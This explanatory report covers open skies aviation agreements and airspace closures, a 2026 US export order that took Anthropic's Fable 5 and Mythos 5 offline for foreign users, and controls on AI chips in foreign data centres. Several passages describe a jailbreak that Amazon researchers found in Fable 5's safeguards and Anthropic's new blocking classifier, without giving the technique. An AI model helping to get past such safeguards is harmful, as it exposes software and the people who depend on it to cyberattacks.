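Governments are still opening routes. Argentina has signed more than 14 new or revised agreements since it adopted an open skies policy in 2024, according to IATA's *Argentina's Open Skies boosts the international market* (2025). In November 2025, 87 states sent negotiators to an ICAO event in the Dominican Republic to bargain over routes, the aviation site ALA reported.

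### Traffic, fares and direct flights

Countries that open their skies to each other often have strong trade and tourism already, so economists have had to separate the effects of liberal agreements from those existing ties. Piermartini and Rousová used a gravity model, which predicts traffic between two countries from factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and whether they share a language. They compared the predictions with a score from 0 to 50 for how liberal each agreement was. About 70% of the agreements scored below 15.

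Piermartini and Rousová (2013) estimated in *The Sky Is Not Flat* that open skies agreements between all countries would raise passenger traffic worldwide by 5%, and agreements like those within Europe by 10%. Letting each country designate several airlines, with no other change, would add 0.5%. A government that relaxes one clause and keeps the others may see almost no change, because an airline allowed to enter a route still cannot compete if both governments fix its fares and the number of seats it offers.

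Piermartini and Rousová's traffic figures all come from 2005, so their study could not follow the same countries before and after they signed an agreement. As a check, they matched pairs of countries that were alike in other respects but had more or less liberal agreements. Among 632 matched pairs, more liberal agreements were associated with about 17% more traffic. Across all 2,441 pairs, the difference was about 5%, too little to distinguish from chance. One possible reason is that governments kept tight rules on the routes where their own airlines had the most to lose, which would make liberal agreements look less effective than they were.

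Clifford Winston and Jia Yan (2015) modelled demand, fares, flight frequency and competition on 500 major international routes between 2005 and 2009, about a third of them under open skies agreements. In the introduction to their paper, Brookings' *Open skies*, they estimate that the agreements cut fares on the American routes in their sample by almost 15%. Including the benefit of more frequent flights, they estimate that passengers gained at least $4 billion a year, roughly a fifth of the airlines' revenue on those routes. They thought that agreements with the remaining large markets would bring another $4 billion. Brookings' *You're saving 15 percent on airfare thanks to open skies agreements* adds that open skies routes had up to 10% more flights than the others even though they carried fewer passengers.

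Cristea and colleagues used a longer record of tickets for flights to and from the United States, from 1993 to 2008. They compared changes after each country signed with changes over the same years in countries that had not yet signed, which removes the effect of fuel prices, new aircraft and other influences shared by both groups. At least five years after signing, outbound traffic was 60% higher than in markets that were still regulated, and new non-stop routes accounted for half of the difference.

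Average fares fell by only 2–4% on comparable trips, but passengers also gained from changing planes less often. Doubling the number of flights in a journey reduced demand as much as a 40% rise in price. After adjusting for this, Cristea and colleagues estimated that prices fell by 8.8% on average. Their estimate in an earlier version, which Winston and Yan cite, was 32%. Whalen found in 2007 that open skies agreements raised fares and did not increase passenger numbers once he accounted for competition and airline alliances, in which carriers sell seats on one another's flights. The agreements therefore probably lower fares, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

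### Who gained

The gains from freer access depended on where passengers lived. Cristea and colleagues estimate that in American cities that got direct international flights, passenger numbers rose by 23.7% and quality-adjusted prices fell by 15.3%. In small cities whose residents still had to connect, passenger numbers rose by 6.8% and quality-adjusted prices fell by 4.6%. The old gateway airports grew, but their share of capacity fell by 11% once airlines could fly directly to other large cities.

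Poorer countries have probably gained less from freer access. Piermartini and Rousová found that richer pairs of countries tended to have more liberal agreements. They also cite Micco and Serebrisky, who found that American open skies agreements cut air freight costs by 9% between 1990 and 2003, but found no significant effect for low-income partners.

Some national airlines failed or were sold after losing their protection. Belgium's Sabena failed in 2001, Hungary's Malév in 2012 and Cyprus Airways in 2015, and Germany's Lufthansa bought the Swiss and Austrian carriers. Open competition was only one cause, since weak management and the collapse in travel after the September 2001 attacks also hurt European airlines. Passengers in these countries kept their flights, mostly on foreign airlines, but their governments could no longer direct a carrier of their own.

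Freer access also harms people who do not fly, because it raises carbon emissions. Fontagné and colleagues analysed tickets between 189 countries from 2012 to 2019 and found that fully liberal agreements cut emissions per passenger by 5–6%, because more people flew direct, while partial agreements had no clear effect. But easier journeys attracted more travellers, and the researchers estimate that existing agreements have raised total emissions by 0.9% and that full liberalisation between every pair of countries would add another 1.7%.

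### When governments close the sky

On 5 June 2017 Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt broke off relations with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism, and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar is a small peninsula almost surrounded by those countries' airspace, so its airline had to use a few narrow corridors and send many flights over Iran.

Qatar complained to the ICAO Council, the agency's 36-state governing body, which can decide disputes about the Chicago Convention. It brought one case under the convention against all four states and another under the transit treaty against only Bahrain, Egypt and the Emirates, because Saudi Arabia had never joined it. The four replied that the closures were countermeasures, otherwise unlawful acts that international law allows in response to another state's wrong. They also argued that an aviation body had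 no authority to judge a dispute about terrorism.

The Council rejected the objection in 2018, and the International Court of Justice dismissed both appeals on 14 July 2020. The court held that a dispute about overflight remains within the Council's jurisdiction even if a state defends itself with arguments from outside aviation. It did not decide whether the closures were lawful, and no other body did either, because the four states reopened their airspace in January 2021 as part of a political settlement. The treaties allowed Qatar to bring a complaint but did not restore its access to the closed airspace during the three and a half years of the dispute.

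India and Pakistan, which both belong to the transit treaty, have a similar history. India stopped Pakistani overflights in 1971 after a hijacking, and the International Court of Justice ruled in 1972 that the ICAO Council could hear Pakistan's complaint. In April 2025, after a deadly attack on tourists in Kashmir, each country closed its airspace to the other's airlines, and both renewed the bans monthly into 2026.

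The largest closure followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Britain, the EU, Canada and the United States banned Russian aircraft within about a week, and Russia shut out airlines from 36 countries. Russia had never joined the transit treaty, so Western airlines had only bilateral permissions to cross Siberia, which they lost in the crisis. Finnair had built its business on the short route from Helsinki to East Asia, and its flight to Tokyo lengthened from about nine and a half hours to about thirteen.

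These bans were still in force at the start of 2026, and they had shifted business to airlines from countries that had not imposed them. Chinese carriers kept flying over Siberia, so they used less fuel and time than their European and American competitors. In October 2025 the US Transportation Department proposed barring Chinese airlines from flying over Russia on flights to and from the United States. It could do so because those flights also needed American permission to land.

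## Can a government cut off foreign users of its companies' models?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two American AI models. Their developer, Anthropic, switched both off worldwide within five hours, three days after releasing them, and the public version did not return until 1 July. The government could clearly cut off foreign users in practice, but its legal authority to do so is much less clear, because a customer who sued dropped the case once the models came back.

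### The order of 12 June

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a few trusted organisations for cyber defence under a programme called Project Glasswing.

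Anthropic and the Trump administration were already in dispute. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using the company's models. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use them for any lawful purpose unless autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance were excluded.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called the administration. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. on 12 June the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details.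 The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model to any country or to any "foreign person", wherever they were. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the requirement covered British hospitals, Canadian programmers in Seattle and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

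Lutnick did not bar American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It left its older models running.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list includes more than 100 American institutions, including government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

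The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the result an uneasy truce. Anthropic promised to give government testers early access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, to tell officials quickly about serious bypasses, and to set aside staff and computing capacity for joint research. Foreign users of Mythos 5 waited longer because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over partners abroad on 30 June.

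### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and former White House AI czar, gave the government's version the day after the shutdown. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a jailbreak (a way around the model's safeguards), and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly". An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by pausing access.

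Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The company had seen the technique reveal a few minor software flaws, all of them already known and within reach of other public models. Before launch, testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that no developer can prevent every narrow bypass, so recalling models over one would stop almost all new releases.

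Anthropic's later tests support its account, though the company had an interest in the result. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and all eight models tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. The eight included Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that no American order could withdraw. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security firm, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had given her the report.

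The government published no technical evidence. Officials reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. But Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that nobody explained the basis for this suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

The administration had a better argument for a pause than for a ban. Anthropic itself had described Mythos as too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards separated the public from it. A narrow bypass might be a sign of wider ones, and officials could not rule that out in a day. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote, in a post that Kahn quotes, that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government will eventually believe it. But a pause to check the safeguards did not require treating foreigners differently from Americans, since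 an American criminal could have used the same bypass.

Anthropic ended the technical dispute by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It reported that the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but also stopped harmless coding requests more often. It also said that testers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

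### The legal grounds

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. It normally publishes its controls, but it can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement privately and immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but that none had previously covered every foreigner in the world.

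Lutnick relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. This might justify keeping Mythos from a Chinese front company, but it is hard to see how it justifies keeping the model from a Canadian law firm, unless every foreign customer is a likely route to one of those services.

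The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It has no list of target countries, so it fits a worldwide ban better, but it requires agencies to consult each other and the government to give public notice before identifying such a technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what entitled him to skip it. They also asked whether other models, including ones anyone can download, had the same capability.

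Even a valid use of both provisions would cover only "technology", which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. The law firm Mayer Brown points out that Lutnick did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos was needed for. The department had also never before treated a model, rather than its weights or source code, as the controlled technology. A year earlier it had rescinded its rule on weights on the grounds that it burdened American innovation.

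### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Suppose a lawyer in Toronto asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract. The request goes to servers run by Anthropic's provider, where the model runs and returns a page of text. The lawyer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The order applies only if this exchange counts as an export of the model.

If the user is a Canadian lawyer working in Chicago, the government also needs the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. The rule applies only if the lawyer's exchange with the model releases such technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that it does not. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release and that potential access to technology is not one. BIS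 had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over a network, without giving them the technology or source code, was not an export. Those opinions were still on its website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

The government's best reply is that if enough answers can transfer a model's abilities, providing them begins to look like exporting the model. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. But the Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to the source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It would be odd to treat the slow extraction of a model's abilities more strictly. The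 distillation argument would also fit a customer sending millions of systematic queries better than it fits an ordinary user, since one summary of a contract transfers almost nothing.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government. A law professor who had worked on national security at the Justice Department, he called the legal framework "facially plausible". He wrote on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, so he had to consider several things the government might be controlling. Model weights fit the definition of technology most easily, but controlling them would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees, since customers never receive them. Outputs could also qualify. If the regulations control a tool for cyberattacks, an answer that helps someone build that tool may be information needed to develop it.

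Rozenshtein thought it "far from clear" that using a model remotely was an export, and in January the House had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access. He and the Harvard essay therefore disagree mainly about outputs. The essay argues that Lutnick restricted the models themselves, without naming any dangerous output or any controlled item that such output would help to make. The essay is more convincing on this point, because Rozenshtein's theory would support a licence requirement for particular kinds of answer. As he acknowledged, to extend that requirement to all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers.

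Anthropic might also have argued that Fable was exempt because the regulations do not apply to software already in wide public circulation. Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute either. The Treasury already bars some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind those sanctions protects the free exchange of "informational materials", which may well include a model's answers.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to cancel the order. It had built its platform on Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the export control statute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from the company's lawyers, reports that Legion dropped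 the suit after access returned. No judge therefore ruled on whether answering a prompt is an export.

Anthropic publicly disputed the order but obeyed it the same evening, without waiting for a ruling. The company was preparing to go public at a valuation of about $965 billion, and defying the order would have risked prosecution over a model it hoped to restore within days. A supplier state can rely on this kind of pressure even when its legal argument is weak.

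### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government soon got a similar result from OpenAI without issuing an order. In late June two White House offices asked the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the U.S. government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

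OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Fortune (2026) reports that the company called the arrangement voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. An executive order of 2 June had asked agencies to design a scheme for developers to voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before wider release, but the scheme did not exist yet. OpenAI objected to making the process permanent, arguing that it kept the best tools from users, including "cyber defenders, and global partners who need them" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*).

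The White House cleared the wider launch after technical tests and talks with executives, according to DW (2026), and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of "many changes" made after discussions with officials. Outsiders cannot judge how much the delay improved the model's safety, because neither side listed the changes.

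Two weeks earlier, an official had told Axios that no other model on the market was as dangerous as Mythos, and that any model that dangerous would have to go through the administration first. Another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". The GPT-5.6 case supports that description. OpenAI's consent was voluntary only in a limited sense, because it had just watched the government take a competitor's product offline. Foreign users also have less to challenge than Legion had, because when the government makes a request, there is no order for a court to cancel.

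Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, opposed the wider policy. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), he warned that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril". His worry gained force in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Cutting off foreign users achieves less when they can get a comparable model from a rival supplier.

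### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and leading developers had given it access before release. It helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the model's June launch. But in early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving the institute access, although comparable American organisations had it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch.

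Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes an American official's explanation, "Because they're American companies". The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, and that the aim was to secure American systems before partners saw the models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that the two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before Politico's report. British testers could still examine a withheld model after its release, but they could not warn the developer of flaws beforehand.

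On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, though *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story, adds that neither Trump's representatives nor the companies immediately responded to questions. Britain had little to bargain with in the meantime. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute cannot legally compel a company to share a model and relies on the developers' goodwill. In September that goodwill failed as soon as the developers' own government asked for something else.

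### How allies read the ban

Keir Starmer's government spent days lobbying Washington for a British exemption from the June ban. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. Officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to all countries at once. Some people had expected close allies to do better. New Statesman (2026) had placed Britain ahead of the European Union because of its intelligence alliance with the United States and its AI Security Institute. It drew on *Europe 2031*, a scenario published a day earlier, in which Washington ranks countries by alliance and gives Britain better access than most of Europe. In June, however, allies and rivals got the same treatment, and the first exemptions went to American institutions.

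British politicians disagreed about what to learn from the ban. The MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5, and described its loss as part of a longer decline in British technology. Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, blamed a policy that put safety ahead of building competitive AI at home. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for president in 2027, called the ban a "wake-up call". Nolan reports that the ban renewed demands across Europe for AI systems under national control, though many governments had started such programmes well before June.

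The US administration criticised Europe for lacking a strong AI industry of its own, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), and the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

South Korea featured in the episode mainly as an object of American suspicion. Semafor reported that US officials worried about Anthropic giving Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecoms company. If that is right, an alliance with the US may not be enough for a country's firms to keep their access to American models. Access could also depend on how US officials judge the firms' Chinese suppliers, customers and shareholders, and a Korean company would have no obvious way to contest that judgement.

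By August, allies still had no assured place in the new testing scheme. The White House planned to keep the framework private, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether foreign governments could count as "trusted partners" with early access.

### Dependence, and how much nineteen days can show

The June ban showed that one government can withdraw a model from users in every other country within hours by writing to one company. The licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so keeping a copy of Fable in a Frankfurt data centre instead of one in Virginia would not have avoided the ban. Anthropic's foreign customers had no notice, whereas the Bermuda air agreement of 1946 required Britain and the United States to give twelve months' notice before stopping each other's airlines.

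The immediate harm is harder to measure. Fable 5 had been public for three days, and customers could fall back on Anthropic's older models or on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They lost the newest model's advantage over the next best, which may be small for tasks such as summarising contracts. Security teams had more at stake, and more than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift the ban. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a former deputy national cyber director as saying that companies had been using Mythos to find weaknesses and that the ban left them less time to prepare for attackers with similar tools.

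A ban that lasted several months, or covered every American model, would have been a much harder test. Customers might have switched permanently to Chinese or open-weight models, and American developers would then have lost part of their market and Washington part of its influence. Customers might equally have found that nothing else was good enough. The nineteen-day ban was too short to show which would happen, and most businesses could wait it out.

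It is also uncertain why the government gave way. Anthropic had fixed the bypass and promised closer cooperation, but American companies were complaining, members of Congress were asking questions, and a lawsuit was pending. If the fix mattered more, a future developer can expect to get its model back by satisfying the government's testers. If domestic pressure mattered more, the outcome depended on how the order happened to be worded. Lutnick defined the ban by nationality, which Anthropic could not check, so Americans lost the models too. Blocking by location is much easier, and Anthropic already prohibits use of its products from inside China. An order against users in a single country would give American customers no reason to complain, so Washington could keep it in place for much longer.

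## How far do controls on AI chips reach into other countries' data centres?

The June order against Anthropic concerned models that an American company operated itself. The United States also claims authority over chips that foreign companies own and run in their own countries. Since 19 November 2026 it has required licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. A Malaysian firm that rents out machines in Malaysia may therefore need permission from the US government before it takes on a big Chinese customer.

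### How American law applies to a chip abroad

American export rules still apply to goods after the first sale. If a company in Singapore sells its Nvidia servers to a buyer in Thailand, the sale is a re-export and can require an American licence, even though neither party is American. An in-country transfer, in which the goods stay in one foreign country but pass to a new user or a new use, can also require a licence.

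Most advanced AI chips are made outside the United States. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and finished servers can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without passing through the United States. The foreign direct product rule brings them under American law anyway. It covers a foreign-made item if specified American technology or software went directly into making it, or if the factory's essential equipment is a product of American technology. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on such equipment, so the rule can also cover chips that no American company designed.

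Washington can also require a licence because of who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the goods. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023) describes the rules of October 2022, which aimed to stop China from obtaining advanced chips, building supercomputers and making advanced chips of its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised those rules a year later. From 17 November 2023, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, wherever the company took delivery. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026 because exporters had become unsure whether it still applied.

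A Malaysian subsidiary of Alibaba therefore could not buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could rent them. Under the bureau's old advice, access over a network was not an export, and this applied to rented computing power, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer receives the results of a computation but never takes possession of a chip.

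### The Diffusion Rule and its long end

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to manage the spread of AI computing worldwide. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required licences for the most advanced chips in every country and sorted countries by the exceptions they could use. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, 18 allies and partners could import chips under a general exception, while other countries not under the arms embargo could receive only limited amounts without a licence.

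The bureau measured those amounts in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, the standard chip for training AI in 2023 and 2024, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. Each country in the middle group had a basic allowance of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027. A single buyer could also import 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without any of it counting against the national allowance.

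The Diffusion Rule also controlled model weights for the first time. Developers would have needed a licence to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, except to companies from the 18 favoured countries. The control could also have covered weights that a foreign company trained in its own country on American chips.

Most countries resented their place in the ranking. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top group, so Germany could buy freely while neighbouring Poland could not. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), companies were generally due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another.

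The text nevertheless stayed in the regulations for eighteen more months, and companies could not tell which of its provisions were still valid. *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026) describes the confusion this caused over the older headquarters test. The control on weights was still in the regulations when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June 2026, though he did not rely on it. In November, the bureau formally removed that control and most of the Diffusion Rule, but it kept one important provision, which extends the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips to every destination.

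### Bargains with the Gulf

The Trump administration negotiated with individual governments instead of ranking them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed licences for advanced chips since 2023, partly because American officials feared the chips would reach China. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as the ones it built at home, and to bring its national security rules closer to American ones. Reuters reported a preliminary plan to let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

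In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company. Each could buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if it met strict security and reporting requirements.

The security conditions serve the purpose of export controls because inspectors can check that the chips are still in their data centres and have not gone to China. The matching investment requirement does not prevent smuggling and is closer to a price for access, which Washington could charge because the Gulf states had money and no comparable alternative supplier.

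### The rule of November 2026

Southeast Asian countries got stricter terms without a negotiation. American investigators suspected that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had passed Nvidia chips on to Chinese companies. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) puts the shipments at more than $7.5 billion and notes that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 12 November Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. Four days later the Commerce Department announced an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment on it.

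The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the fullest account of the rule's terms, explains that anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips abroad needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. "Knowledge" in American export law includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by not asking about a data centre's customers. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions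 on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that data centres and exporters must check customers for indirect as well as direct ownership.

The licence duty also applies when only the use of a chip changes. If a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, bought its servers for local banks and later turns them over to a Chinese AI developer, the change can count as an in-country transfer even though the servers have not moved. This applies whether or not the operator took part in the original purchase, and the operator cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made equipment that contains only a small share of American parts.

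Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". There is an exception for commercial recommendation systems. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) describes it as narrow and says it would help businesses such as the online retailer Sea and TikTok's local operations.

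Separately, advanced chips now need a licence to enter Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Lutnick decided that these countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. A Singaporean cloud company therefore needs a licence to equip a new data centre in Singapore with these chips, while Amazon or Microsoft can equip one there without it. According to Morrison Foerster, the exemption covers only the country licences, so an American operator would still need permission to serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

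### Counting to twelve million

Compute becomes "significant" above 12,000,000 TPP, or about 758 Nvidia H100s at 15,824 TPP each. Nvidia's newer B200 scores between about 36,000 and 40,000 depending on the version, so 300 to 330 of them, or a little over four of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, reach the threshold. The Diffusion Rule would have let a single buyer in Malaysia import more than twice that much compute each year without a licence.

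With 758 H100s, a Chinese developer could complete the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 model in about five months. DeepSeek reported that this run took about 2.8 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same TPP. V3 was released in December 2024, and the developer of a frontier model in 2026 needs far more computing, but a smaller developer could still train a useful model below the limit or adapt an existing one.

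The limit applies to the combined total across "linked data centres", meaning sites that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. An operator with 400 H100s serving Chinese companies in Johor and another 400 in Batam, across the strait in Indonesia, has a total of about 12.7 million TPP if the sites are linked. Otherwise each site is counted separately, at about 6.3 million. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

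A Chinese developer could therefore get round the rule by renting 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. It could not easily train one large model on them, because that requires chips to exchange data constantly over very fast connections, but it could run ten experiments or answer its users' queries. So the limit restricts large training runs much more than everyday use, which fits the rule's stated aim of hindering Chinese companies that train advanced models.

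### Does renting count as exporting?

The bureau regulated the chip and attached conditions to its use, rather than declaring that renting out a computer is an export. Wiley describes this as narrowing the old advice without entirely overturning it. This leaves a gap for operators who bought their chips lawfully before November. It is at least arguable whether continuing to serve an existing customer is a new transfer, and the main threat against these operators is that they will get no more chips. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's assertions about whether such arrangements were legal before the rule "contestable."

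Congress has considered closing the gap. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January by 369 votes to 22, would let the Commerce Department control access over a network as it controls exports. The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act* lists the bill as referred to the Senate's banking committee. In June its sponsor, Mike Lawler, offered the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Lawler (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, defines remote access to include a foreign person's "reckless, or negligent" access to a controlled item through a network connection, so a cloud company could not defend itself by saying it had never checked its customers.

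The definition applies to more than chips. If the department put a model on its control list, the definition would probably cover a foreigner typing a question into that model. It is unclear whether current law covers this. The November rule has made such coverage less likely for now by removing model weights from the list.

### Closing a loophole or governing someone else's territory

The case for the rule is that the earlier controls made little sense without it. Chinese companies could not import the best chips but could rent them in Johor, so American exporters lost sales while China kept much of the benefit. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the change in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the best American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

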